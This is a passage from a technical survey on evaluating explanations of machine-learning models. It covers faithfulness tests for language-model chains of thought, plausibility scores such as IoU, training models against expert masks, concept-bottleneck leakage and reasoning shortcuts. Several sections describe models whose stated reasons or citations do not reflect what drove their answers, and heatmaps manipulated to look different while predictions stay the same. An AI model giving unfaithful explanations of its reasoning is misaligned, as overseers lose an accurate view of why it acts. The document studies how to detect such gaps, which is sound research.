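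Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every paper introducing a metric include a standard card. It would list the property measured, the level of evaluation, the assumptions, a summary of the evidence that the metric works, its known failures, and which metric takes priority when two conflict. The most useful entry may be "gaming risk", which describes how a method could get a good score without improving the explanation. Their example for the deletion metric is a method that picks features whose removal makes the input look so unnatural that the model's confidence collapses.

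The same example mistakenly treats a high area under the deletion curve as good, when a good explanation should produce a steep fall and therefore a low area. To prevent this mistake, the card's template needs an entry for whether high or low scores are better. A team testing prior knowledge could also use the card for existing metrics, adding how it replaced deleted features, the random baseline for each model, and whether it put the knowledge into the model or the explanation method. The card would let readers see why two teams got different results, though it cannot make a poor metric valid.

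### Written explanations by language models

A language model can explain its answer in sentences, which have no feature scores to rank. Dembinsky and colleagues found that researchers had applied only two of the 41 groups of metrics to written explanations. Specialised tests, however, can check whether the stated reason affects the answer.

Some of these tests apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers:

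- In early answering, the researcher cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer immediately. If the answer is the same after one sentence as after ten, the other nine probably had little influence.
- The filler-token test replaces the reasoning with meaningless symbols, such as a row of dots.
- Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning. If the answer changes, it depended on something other than the stated reasons.

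A counterfactual edit tests an explanation written after the answer. The researcher adds to the question a word that changes the answer, then checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. CC-SHAP instead compares how strongly each input word influences the answer with how strongly it influences the explanation. Simulatability measures whether the explanation makes the answer easier to predict.

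A model can pass or fail these tests for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. For example, it may reach the same answer from a shortened chain of thought because it worked through the missing steps internally. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) therefore tests the metrics themselves. The researchers edit facts that a model relies on, so they know which of two explanations fits the model's reasoning. They then count how often a metric scores the faithful explanation higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

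In a test of seven metrics on four tasks with two language models, no metric beat guessing on every task with both models. CC-SHAP generally did better than counterfactual edits and simulatability on explanations written after the answer. For chains of thought, the best metric depended on the task. CC-SHAP did well on fact checking, while paraphrasing did well on counting objects. The models had 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the ranking may be different for today's much larger models. But a single metric is weak evidence that a written explanation is faithful.

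*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) likewise acknowledges that there is no gold standard for measuring faithfulness. It examines whether improving a model on one faithfulness metric also improves its scores on others, and argues for using several metrics.

A researcher can test whether a language model uses the knowledge supplied to it by changing that knowledge. Suppose a database entry says that two drugs are dangerous together, and the model advises against the combination and cites the entry. The researcher replaces the entry with one that says the combination is safe, and asks again. If the advice reverses, the entry influenced it. If the advice stays the same, the model may have relied on its training, and the citation is doubtful. The model may also have rejected the new entry because the entry contradicted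 its training, so invented drug names make a cleaner test.

This shows whether the model uses the knowledge, but not whether the knowledge makes its explanations more faithful. To find that out, the researcher needs to run the same faithfulness tests with and without the database entries, on questions that the model answers correctly both times. A higher pass rate with the entries would support the claim that the knowledge helps. An increase in citations would not support it, because a model can cite a passage it did not use, as in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment.

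## Measuring agreement with the knowledge without circular reasoning

Once a team has checked that its explanations reflect the model, it can ask whether they agree with what experts know. A dermatologist would rightly distrust a network whose heatmaps highlight a coloured patch, even if they faithfully reflect the model. Plausibility scores measure this agreement and are easy to compute once someone has written the expert knowledge down. But they can mislead when the developers used the same knowledge to train the model or design the explanation method.

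### Scores for heatmaps and counterfactuals

For images, an expert usually draws a mask around the region that ought to matter. Intersection over union, or IoU, compares this mask with the part of the image that the heatmap highlights:

IoU = (pixels in both) / (pixels in at least one).

Suppose the heatmap and the mask cover 100 pixels each and share 25. Together they cover 175 pixels, so the IoU is 25/175, or .14. If a change to the model raises the overlap to 60 pixels, the combined area falls to 140 and the IoU rises to 60/140, or .43. The score triples even though the overlap grows by a factor of 2.4. How bad a score of .14 is depends on the size of the image. In an image of 400 pixels, a heatmap placed at random would share 25 pixels with the mask on average, so .14 is roughly the score expected by chance.

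A heatmap scores every pixel, so the researcher must decide how many to count as highlighted. *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) counts the top 30%. It also points out that IoU can hide missed targets. For example, if a scan contains one diseased area of 80 pixels and four of 5 pixels each, a heatmap that covers only the large area has an IoU of .80 but misses four of the five areas.

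The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) defines, needs no such threshold. It counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the right object, and the score is the number of hits divided by the number of attempts. But *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that always pointing at the centre of the image does surprisingly well, presumably because photographers put their subject there. A fair test therefore includes the centre as a baseline.

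Both scores assume that a good heatmap overlaps the region people marked, as *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) notes. If a model recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tracks and score badly.

Sometimes experts know only which features should not matter. The researcher can then measure the share of the total attribution that falls on those features. A lower share is better, but this measure also needs careful interpretation. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a watermark over the object in a photograph. The watermark doesn't help identify the object, but a good model may have to detect it in order to discount it, so a faithful heatmap would give it some importance.

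For counterfactuals, the usual score is the share that satisfies known constraints, such as the rule that age cannot fall. *A Framework for Feasible Counterfactual Exploration incorporating Causality, Sparsity and Density* (2024) calls a counterfactual feasible only if it also produces the desired output. Without that condition, a method could score 100% by returning every record unchanged. Mahajan and colleagues measured the share that satisfied the age rule on census data. Their method trained on people's judgements reached nearly 80% after 100 labelled counterfactuals. Where they knew the true causal relationships, they also calculated how probable each counterfactual was under those relationships.

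### Scoring a model against its own training target

Suppose the overlap in the first example rose from 25 to 60 pixels because the developers trained the model with a penalty for importance outside the mask. The rise in IoU from .14 to .43 then shows only that training reduced the penalty it was designed to reduce. IoU cannot distinguish a model that now relies on the marked region from one whose heatmaps changed more than its reasoning.

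Counterfactual methods can be circular in the same way. *Feasible and Desirable Counterfactual Generation by Preserving Human Defined Constraints* (Afrabandpey and Spranger, 2022) describes a search that rejects every step that would break a constraint, so its counterfactuals score high on feasibility by design. The circularity does less harm here, because a loan applicant benefits from feasible advice, and anyone can check that the advice flips the model's output. People in the study also judged the constrained counterfactuals significantly more feasible and desirable. Adding each user's own constraints increased satisfaction but did not significantly increase desirability. The participants were judging the quality of the advice, so these results don't show whether they understood the model better.

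With heatmaps, the circularity goes back to the method that made this kind of training popular. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask an expert to mark the irrelevant features of each training example. The program then minimises

E + λ₁ Σ (Aₙᵢ gₙᵢ)² + λ₂ Σ θⱼ².

Here E is the usual prediction error, and the last term is a standard penalty on the size of the weights θ. Aₙᵢ is 1 if the expert marked feature i of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The gradient gₙᵢ measures how fast the model's outputs change with that feature (strictly, the gradient of the summed logarithms of the class probabilities). Multiplying by A leaves only the gradients of the marked features, and squaring them gives large ones a large penalty. The weight λ₁ should make the first two terms similar in size, and it was 1,000 in most of the experiments. Ross and colleagues chose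 to shrink the irrelevant gradients instead of enlarging the relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

The first experiment tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test, compared with 96% on digits without squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to about 96%. A second experiment used medical data with flower measurements mixed in. Removing the flower measurements from the test set reduced accuracy from 92% to 81%, but hardly changed it if training had penalised those features.

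These accuracy results are good evidence that the penalty changed what the networks rely on, because a network that still used the grey squares would have failed the test. The heatmaps from the penalised networks are much weaker evidence, because Ross and colleagues compute them from gradients and the penalty acts on gradients.

The accuracy results still don't show that the expert's marks were necessary. Ross and colleagues also trained a network normally, marked the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trained a second network to avoid them. On the digits, one round of this restored the baseline accuracy without any marks from an expert. Someone still has to decide which network's predictions are based on better reasons, but that takes one judgement instead of thousands of annotations.

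### The skin-lesion experiment

CDEP, the method that Rieger and colleagues used to make a skin-cancer network ignore coloured patches, replaces the gradient with a score for a whole group of features. To calculate the score, a program follows the image through the network layer by layer. At each layer it splits the result into a part β that comes from the chosen group and a part γ that comes from everything else, so that the two always add up to the network's actual result. Training then minimises

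E + λ Σ |β(xₙ, S) − tₙ,S|,

where S is a group of features in image xₙ and tₙ,S is the importance that the developers think it should have.

To find the patches, the researchers divided each image into segments of similar colour and selected those whose average colour was far from typical Caucasian skin. For these segments, t is zero. The researchers used a network already trained to recognise everyday objects and retrained only its last layers on the skin images.

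With CDEP, the AUC on test images without patches rose slightly, from .87 to .89. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random cancer above a random harmless lesion. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data gave .88. CDEP's F1 was .02 higher than that simpler approach's, both on these images and on the full test set. That lead is uncertain because each method had only three training runs, with standard deviations of up to .012.

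The test also misses the most dangerous case, in which the network dismisses a cancer because of a patch beside it. No cancer in the collection has a patch beside it, so neither test set covers this case. The researchers could have tested it by pasting patches onto pictures of cancers.

The CDEP heatmaps are less circular evidence than those of Ross and colleagues, because they come from Grad-CAM, not the explanation method used in the penalty. Grad-CAM assigned less importance to the patches after training with CDEP. But the heatmaps cover only a selection of correctly classified images, and there is no count over the whole test set.

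A later comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), found no benefit on real skin images without patches. Accuracy was 88.4% with ordinary training, 88.1% with the penalty of Ross and colleagues and 87.9% with CDEP, with overlapping margins of error. Accuracy can miss small improvements when most lesions are harmless, so this does not rule out a small gain in F1. On digits with misleading grey squares, the same two penalties raised accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8% and 97.1%, which suggests that gains on artificial cues are a poor guide to gains on real ones.

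Rieger and colleagues warn that CDEP will produce a biased model if the developer supplies biased reasons, and one of their experiments shows how hard it can be to know the right reasons. Many people would forbid a model that predicts re-arrest from using race. The researchers instead trained such a model to give race more importance, so that it could learn how the other features differ between groups. A score that penalized attribution to forbidden features such as race would have ranked this model last. Yet among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share wrongly rated as high risk fell from 47% to 39%, compared with 44% when the researchers hid race from the model. Among white defendants who did not reoffend, it fell from 22% to 20%.

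### Whether better heatmaps go with better predictions

If training a model to look in the right place makes it rely on the right evidence, its heatmaps and its predictions on unfamiliar data should improve together. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this on chest X-rays in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one dataset, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and in the test set 90% came from another. In a second dataset, most training patients with pneumonia had been X-rayed from the same side, front or back, and the test set reversed the pattern. A network that had learned to recognise the hospital or the view would do badly on the test.

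They compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks. Two of these, GradMask and the method of Ross and colleagues, penalize large gradients outside the mask. The other three use copies of the X-rays in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled. One just trains the network on these copies. ActDiff makes the network respond similarly to the original and the copy, and the adversarial method does the same with a second network trained to tell the two responses apart. The table gives averages over ten training runs. Guessing would give an AUC of .50, and the IoU measures how much the gradient heatmaps overlap with the masks.

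| Training method | Enlarged heart: AUC | Enlarged heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .70 | .40 | .20 | .10 |
| Shuffled copies only | .77 | .38 | .56 | .07 |
| ActDiff | .73 | .62 | .68 | .08 |
| Adversarial | .68 | .36 | .62 | .10 |
| GradMask | .74 | .57 | .49 | .17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | .57 | .38 | .21 | .11 |

For pneumonia, ActDiff improved the predictions most, but its heatmaps agreed slightly less with the masks. GradMask had the best heatmaps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. For enlarged hearts, the network trained on shuffled copies predicted best, although its average heatmap fell even more on the shoulders than the ordinary network's did. Heatmaps and predictions improved together across training runs only in an artificial task that involved counting crosses beside a misleading box.

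Viviano and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are a doubtful way to tell whether a model has learned a misleading cue. Their data support this for the methods they tested, but the datasets were small and the reversals between training and test were extreme. For enlarged hearts, the mask was just a circle that cut off the edges of the image, so a high IoU means little more than that the heatmap avoided the edges. A misleading cue can also lie inside the mask, where none of the penalties would discourage the model from using it. And if the heatmaps were unfaithful, the networks' reasoning could have improved without the heatmaps showing it.

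A larger experiment addresses some of these doubts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a cue linked to the type of clothing. The cue was a coloured square, the choice of background or a tint over the whole image. They knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing, so the mask was correct. They then tested the networks on images where the cue was random.

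Penalties on the heatmap raised the share of importance inside the mask by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. Both methods use the same mask, but only the copies remove the cue from some of the training data. The penalty just discourages the network from appearing to use it. The copies helped little against the tint, because the clothing keeps its colour when it is cut out of the image.

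Dembinsky and colleagues attribute this to training that optimises the score itself. Their results are also evidence against relying on any other single score. When the background was strongly linked to the clothing, training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate and less dependent on the background, yet all six explanation methods they tried scored lower on a deletion-based test of faithfulness.

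Other recent results are mixed and depend on the task. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) used human annotations to train the difference between a network's heatmaps for two classes. This raised the AUC for detecting synthetic faces from .602 to .651 but did not improve results on the other generalisation tasks. *CAMAL* (2026) reports that training a network's attention with object masks made the attention more faithful and better aligned with the masks, but improved task performance only modestly. In *Where Not to Learn* (2026), one penalty improved both accuracy and the pointing-game score, while a second mainly improved the pointing-game score and had little effect on accuracy. Both penalties would have looked successful if only the pointing-game score had been reported.

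When plausibility rises, the experts' annotations may not be the cause. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) trained models to classify clinical reports, with and without passages that experts had marked as reasons for the classification. Adding more unmarked reports instead produced statistically similar plausibility. Extra reports may well be cheaper for a hospital than annotations.

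### Changing heatmaps without changing predictions

In principle, a model's heatmaps can change almost without limit while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, drastically altered the heatmaps of standard image networks while reducing accuracy by only about one to two percentage points. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain how a classifier's heatmaps can become almost arbitrary while its outputs on the data stay the same. Real images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Training determines how a network behaves on that part, but many explanation methods are sensitive mainly to how it behaves just outside it, where the data impose no constraint.

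Barely visible changes to an image can also transform its heatmap while the network's output stays about the same, as Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) show in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Explanations can vary without deliberate manipulation, too. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that they can depend on the measure of distance researchers choose for representing their data, even when the models perform similarly.

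None of this shows that the heatmaps from Ross and colleagues or Rieger and colleagues were deceptive. Their penalties were meant to change the model's reasoning, and on the digits they clearly did. But a model can satisfy a penalty on heatmaps either by relying on different evidence or by changing only the heatmap, and training will favor whichever reduces the total loss more easily. Rules built into a model can lead to a similar problem, called a reasoning shortcut, where the model satisfies the rules but its concepts don't have their intended meanings.

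### Ways to break the circle, and their limits

The obvious remedy is to hold some knowledge back from training and score the explanations against that. New masks for new images are not enough, because a network that has learned to produce heatmaps centred on clothing will do so for new pictures of clothing too. Viviano and colleagues scored heatmaps on test images, as did Dembinsky and colleagues, and in both studies the heatmaps improved without a matching improvement in the predictions.

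A better approach is to hold back a different piece of knowledge. A team could train a skin-cancer network to ignore coloured patches and then measure how much importance falls on ruler marks, or build a counterfactual method around the rule about age and test it on a rule about education. Choosing how different the held-back knowledge should be is difficult. There is no reason to expect improvement unless it is related to what the model learned, but the test becomes circular again if the knowledge follows from what the model learned.

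Another remedy is to score the model with an explanation method that was not used in training. In the pneumonia experiment, GradMask's penalty on gradients raised the IoU of gradient heatmaps from .10 to .17. Viviano and colleagues also made heatmaps by occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. The IoU of the occlusion heatmaps was .08 both before and after. For enlarged hearts, the IoU rose by .17 with gradients and .09 with occlusion. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise found that improvements carried over well to other gradient-based methods, but weakly and inconsistently to occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which also removes parts of the input.

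A gain in agreement should therefore count for little if it disappears under a different explanation method. If it survives, it is more convincing but not conclusive, since Heo and colleagues found that heatmaps manipulated for one method also changed under others. The second method should at least work on a different principle. For example, if the penalty used gradients, the second method could be occlusion.

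Removing the cue from the test data avoids heatmaps and provides the most direct evidence that the model has changed. It can also show how much the model still relies on the cue. Rieger and colleagues coloured each digit so that its colour revealed the answer, then inverted the colours for the test. CDEP raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31%, which is well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below what a network that ignored colour would achieve. Dembinsky and colleagues test the network on the object alone and on the cue alone. They subtract its accuracy on the cue from its accuracy on the object to get a single number that shows which of the two it depends on more.

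These tests work only for cues that someone has noticed and can separate from the rest of the image. They also measure the model, not its explanations.

A shuffled control, which helps with other claims about prior knowledge, does not remove the circularity. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained one image network on records of where people looked and another on the same records assigned to the wrong images. The first network agreed better with human gaze, which confirms that the content of the records mattered. But the score still measures agreement with where people looked in each image, which only the first network was trained to match.

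### Criteria from independent experts

The remaining option is to have people outside the project decide what a good explanation looks like. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) used this approach for six datasets, working with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine. Specialists rarely reason about single pixels or words, so the benchmark scores groups of pixels or words. In images of gallbladder surgery, for example, a good group of pixels matches an organ. Entrants may not use the score, called FIXScore, in training.

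First, each proposed group receives a score between 0 and 1 for its agreement with the experts. Where the experts have drawn masks, this score is the group's highest IoU with any of them. Second, each pixel receives the average score of the groups that contain it, or 0 if there are none. Third, the scores of all pixels are averaged to give FIXScore.

For example, suppose the gallbladder covers pixels 1 and 2 of a four-pixel image, the liver covers pixels 3 and 4, and a method proposes the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The first group matches the gallbladder exactly and scores 1. The second shares one pixel with each organ, and together with either organ it covers three pixels, so it scores 1/3. Each pixel receives the average score of the groups that contain it, so pixel 1 receives 1, pixel 2 receives 2/3, pixel 3 receives 1/3, and pixel 4, which is in no group, receives 0. The FIXScore is the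 average over the four pixels, .50. Proposing the same perfect groups twice does not raise the score, and leaving part of the image out lowers it.

When nobody has drawn masks, the experts supply a scoring formula instead. For example, cosmologists interpret maps of matter in the universe using voids, which are large empty regions, and clusters, which are dense spots. A group therefore scores well if it consists almost entirely of one or the other.

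Existing methods did poorly, but the score also has some flaws. On the surgical images, treating the whole picture as one group scored .46, while the best segmentation tool, the Segment Anything Model, scored .36. A large organ fills much of the picture, so the whole picture overlaps it well, even though such a group would teach a surgeon nothing. On the maps of matter, random groups scored .55 and the best method .56. The scores therefore need to be compared with simple baselines, and Jin and colleagues caution against comparing them across tasks.

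The criteria can also be less independent than they seem. Jin and colleagues could not find a chest X-ray dataset with both diagnoses and anatomical masks, so they used masks generated by another neural network. An explanation method built on that same network would score well by repeating the network's mistakes.

FIXScore's formula does not include the model's output, so a method that returned the experts' own masks would score a perfect 1 for every model, even one that relied on the brand of the camera. The score can show whether an explanation uses units that surgeons recognise. To find out whether the model also uses those units, a researcher would have to remove one, such as the gallbladder, from the image and see whether the prediction changes.

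## Testing named concepts and rules built into the model

Some developers build the experts' units into the model itself, so they know the model uses them. For example, the concept bottleneck model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays computes the grade only from named findings such as bone spurs. But as with the labelled units of visible neural networks, developers name each part for what they want it to detect. The part may detect something else, even if the model's output is always right.

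### What supports a name

To build a concept bottleneck model, developers use annotated images to train detectors g for named concepts, and they train a final layer h to turn the detectors' scores into an output, so the model computes h(g(x)). The detectors' names are only as reliable as the annotations. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the datasets behind 123 papers on such models. The most popular dataset, a collection of bird photographs used in 72 of the papers, has noisy, missing and subjective concept labels.

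In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) designed a layer that gives names to directions inside an ordinary image network. The layer removes the correlations between the network's internal signals, then aligns chosen axes with labelled examples of concepts such as aeroplanes or people. They report that this does not hurt accuracy. Aeroplanes then tend to score high on the aeroplane axis, but the later layers might not use that axis. A researcher could check by holding it constant and recording how the outputs change. Removing correlations also limits how well the axes can match their concepts. If aeroplanes and open sky usually appear together, two axes that tracked them perfectly would be correlated, so at least one of the whitened axes must track its concept imperfectly.

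Visible neural networks restrict the inputs to each named unit. A unit for DNA repair receives signals only from the genes that a database lists under DNA repair, but it can compute any function of them, and it isn't trained on labels for how active DNA repair was in each patient. Comparing real pathways with random ones tests whether the database as a whole matters. To test whether one unit tracks the process it is named after, a biologist would need to measure that process independently, for example with a laboratory assay on the same samples.

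In a typical neuro-symbolic system, a neural network predicts the concepts, and a rule supplied by the developers computes the output from them. The rule is readable and may be correct. But developers usually train these systems on the final outputs without concept labels, so only the rule constrains the network's concepts to match their names.

### Concept accuracy, including on unfamiliar cases

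Where concept labels exist, the basic test is to compare them with the model's predictions on new cases:

concept accuracy = (number of correct concept predictions) / (n × k),

where n is the number of cases and k the number of concepts, and a score above .5 counts as "present". For rare concepts the F1 score is more informative, because a detector that never reports them can still be highly accurate.

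A model can have high average accuracy on individual concepts and still get at least one concept wrong on many inputs. In one task designed by Skirzyński and colleagues, a model checks whether a completed Sudoku is valid using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. If each concept detector is 98% accurate and the errors are independent, 42% of boards contain at least one wrong concept. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the images, each detector became only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with an error grew from a quarter to more than half.

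Some test cases should differ from the training data, and their results should be reported separately. In another task, Skirzyński and colleagues generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, which differ in their body parts. The training pictures covered six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list named only those six, as annotators would probably have done. In the test, 40% of the robots had feet of an unseen shape. For these robots, the correct value of all six foot concepts is "absent", so concept accuracy can be perfect even though the list cannot record whether the feet are pointed or flat. With every concept set to its true value, the model correctly identified the type of 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. When the list contained only the concept "pointed or flat", the figures were 91% and 93%. Testing on unfamiliar cases can therefore reveal a bad list of concepts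 as well as a bad detector.

### How a soft score leaks

Most concept bottleneck models pass the final layer a score between 0 and 1 for each concept instead of a yes or no. Developers often train the concept predictor and the final layer together by minimising the output error plus λ times the concept error, so anything in a concept's score that helps predict the output reduces the total. Concept leakage occurs when a score carries information that does not belong to its concept.

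Suppose a model should refer patients who have bone spurs or a narrowed joint space, and that the four combinations of having or lacking each sign are equally common.

| Bone spurs | Narrowing | Should refer | Score for bone spurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | .05 |
| No | Yes | Yes | .40 |
| Yes | No | Yes | .95 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | .95 |

Every score is on the correct side of .5, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the bone-spur score of .40 also contains information about narrowing. A final layer that refers everyone with a bone-spur score above .2 is therefore always right, even though it never uses the narrowing score. A radiologist who reads "no bone spurs, narrowing" would wrongly assume that the narrowing score led to the referral.

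Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on a task of this form, where the output is 1 if either of two concepts is present. With λ at 0.01, the scores for the first concept followed the output more closely than the concept itself did. Leakage also arises when the list of concepts is incomplete. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. Treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may encode it in the score for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

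Developers can prevent this by training the final layer separately on the true concepts and passing it only zeros and ones. This lowers accuracy if the listed concepts do not determine the output. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept as a vector, which tends to amplify leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes models with a bypass, in which the final layer also receives information directly from the input. In these models, the concepts cannot fully explain the output.

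### Correcting the concepts

If the parts mean what their names say, correcting a wrong concept should usually improve the output. Researchers call such a correction an intervention and measure

Δ = P[h(t(g(x))) = y] − P[h(g(x)) = y],

where y is the right output and t replaces the chosen scores with the true values. In the knee example, Δ is negative. For the patient with narrowing only, the radiologist confirms that there are no bone spurs, the score changes from .40 to 0, and the model no longer refers the patient. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

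Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, two models that differed only in λ both predicted concepts and outputs with an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers gave each model's final layer the true concepts and compared its accuracy with that of a layer trained on true concepts from the start. One model's layer matched that accuracy, and the other's was 67 percentage points lower.

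Correcting a model's concept predictions can also reduce its accuracy if the concept labels used in training were poor. On the robots, when Skirzyński and colleagues corrected every concept prediction, a model with the right list of concepts improved from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary neural network. When the image-and-text model CLIP had supplied the training labels for the concepts, the same corrections reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. The researchers then fed each model its own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding didn't change whether the model predicted that a concept was present, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the models had relied on information in the decimals. This check requires no expert or concept labels, so it is a sensible first test for leakage.

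The result of a correction test also depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's answers produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's produced 11%. The language model's answers were no better than guesses on whether the robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

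Prior knowledge can remove most of the benefit of correcting concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues prevented the final layer from treating knees as evidence against one type of robot, a plausible but incorrect constraint. Before corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one because it no longer relied on knees, which its detector could not recognise. A developer who checked only this accuracy would have kept the constraint. But correcting every concept raised the constrained model's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unconstrained model.

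Parisini and colleagues treat poor accuracy after correction as certain evidence of leakage in a standard concept bottleneck model, unless the final layer cannot represent the task. Good accuracy does not rule out leakage. In concept embedding models, neither poor nor good accuracy is a reliable sign, because models with more leakage may respond better to corrections.

### Leakage scores

A leakage score measures the extra information directly. For concept i, Parisini and colleagues define concepts-task leakage as

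CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the output. In the knee example, knowing whether there are bone spurs removes 38% of the uncertainty about referral, while the leaky score removes all of it, so CTL is .62. If the score for narrowing does not leak, its CTL is 0 and the average is .31.

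Interconcept leakage is the extra information that the scores contain about one another:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

In the example, bone spurs and narrowing are independent, so the second term is 0. But the score for bone spurs partly reveals narrowing, so the ICL is .41.

Other definitions can give a different result for the same model. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the scores add about the output once all the true concepts are known. This is 0 for the knee model, because the two true concepts already determine who needs a referral. This measure would detect the hidden information about cancer spread, which comes from outside the list, but not information that has moved from one listed concept to another. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025)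 trains one simple classifier on the first few true concepts and another on the model's scores for them, and measures how much better the second predicts the output. It repeats this as it adds concepts, then averages the differences.

Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with the accuracy lost after correction. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from .49 to .84 for CTL and from .41 to .86 for ICL. The correlation for an earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −.06 to .82, and that measure was positive even for models that cannot leak. The .49 came from skin-lesion images, where CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in lost accuracy. That is enough to flag a suspicious model, but not to replace the correction test.

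### Obeying the rule with the wrong concepts

Leakage scores and concept corrections can both miss a reasoning shortcut, in which the model gives correct outputs and obeys the supplied rule but its concepts have the wrong meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training outputs as well as possible without matching the true concepts. Its example is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the car still stops every time, but the explanation it gives is a red light that isn't there. If the same network were used in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could hit pedestrians.

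The problem is clearest when the rule is y = c₁ XOR c₂, which gives 1 if exactly one of the two concepts is present. Suppose a model inverts both concepts.

| True c₁, c₂ | Correct y | Model's c₁, c₂ | Model's y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The model gets every output right by applying the rule to its concepts, but its concept accuracy is 0%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the table already contains every possible case. The inverted scores carry exactly as much information as the true concepts, so both leakage scores are 0. Correcting one of the two concepts makes every output wrong. Correcting both makes every output right again, so a researcher who ran only that test would find nothing wrong.

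Marconato and colleagues show how to count such shortcuts before training a model. Let g be a combination of true concepts, α a mapping from true to learned concepts, and β the supplied rule. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1,

where the 1 is the intended mapping. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, work this out for XOR. Each of the four combinations could map to any of the four, which makes 256 mappings. The outputs are correct as long as 00 and 11 each map to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 each map to 01 or 10. That leaves 2⁴ = 16 mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. The count covers only mappings that always send a given combination to the same concepts, and a model can also learn a mixture of them.

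### What reduces the shortcuts

The formula also shows how much each remedy helps. Labelled concepts rule out mappings that contradict the labels, and an additional task rules out mappings that give wrong answers on that task. Developers can also restrict the architecture so that one detector processes each concept separately, which prevents the model from treating a combination as a unit. The first row of this table gives the counts from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, and the counts in the other rows are calculated with the same formula.

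| What the developers supply for XOR | Shortcuts with any mapping | Shortcuts with one shared detector |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs only | 15 | 1 |
| Also concept labels for the combination 00 | 7 | 0 |
| Also a second output, c₁ AND c₂ | 3 | 0 |

A shared detector rules out every shortcut except the full inversion. Without one, developers would have to label all four combinations to eliminate every shortcut, and that number doubles with each additional concept.

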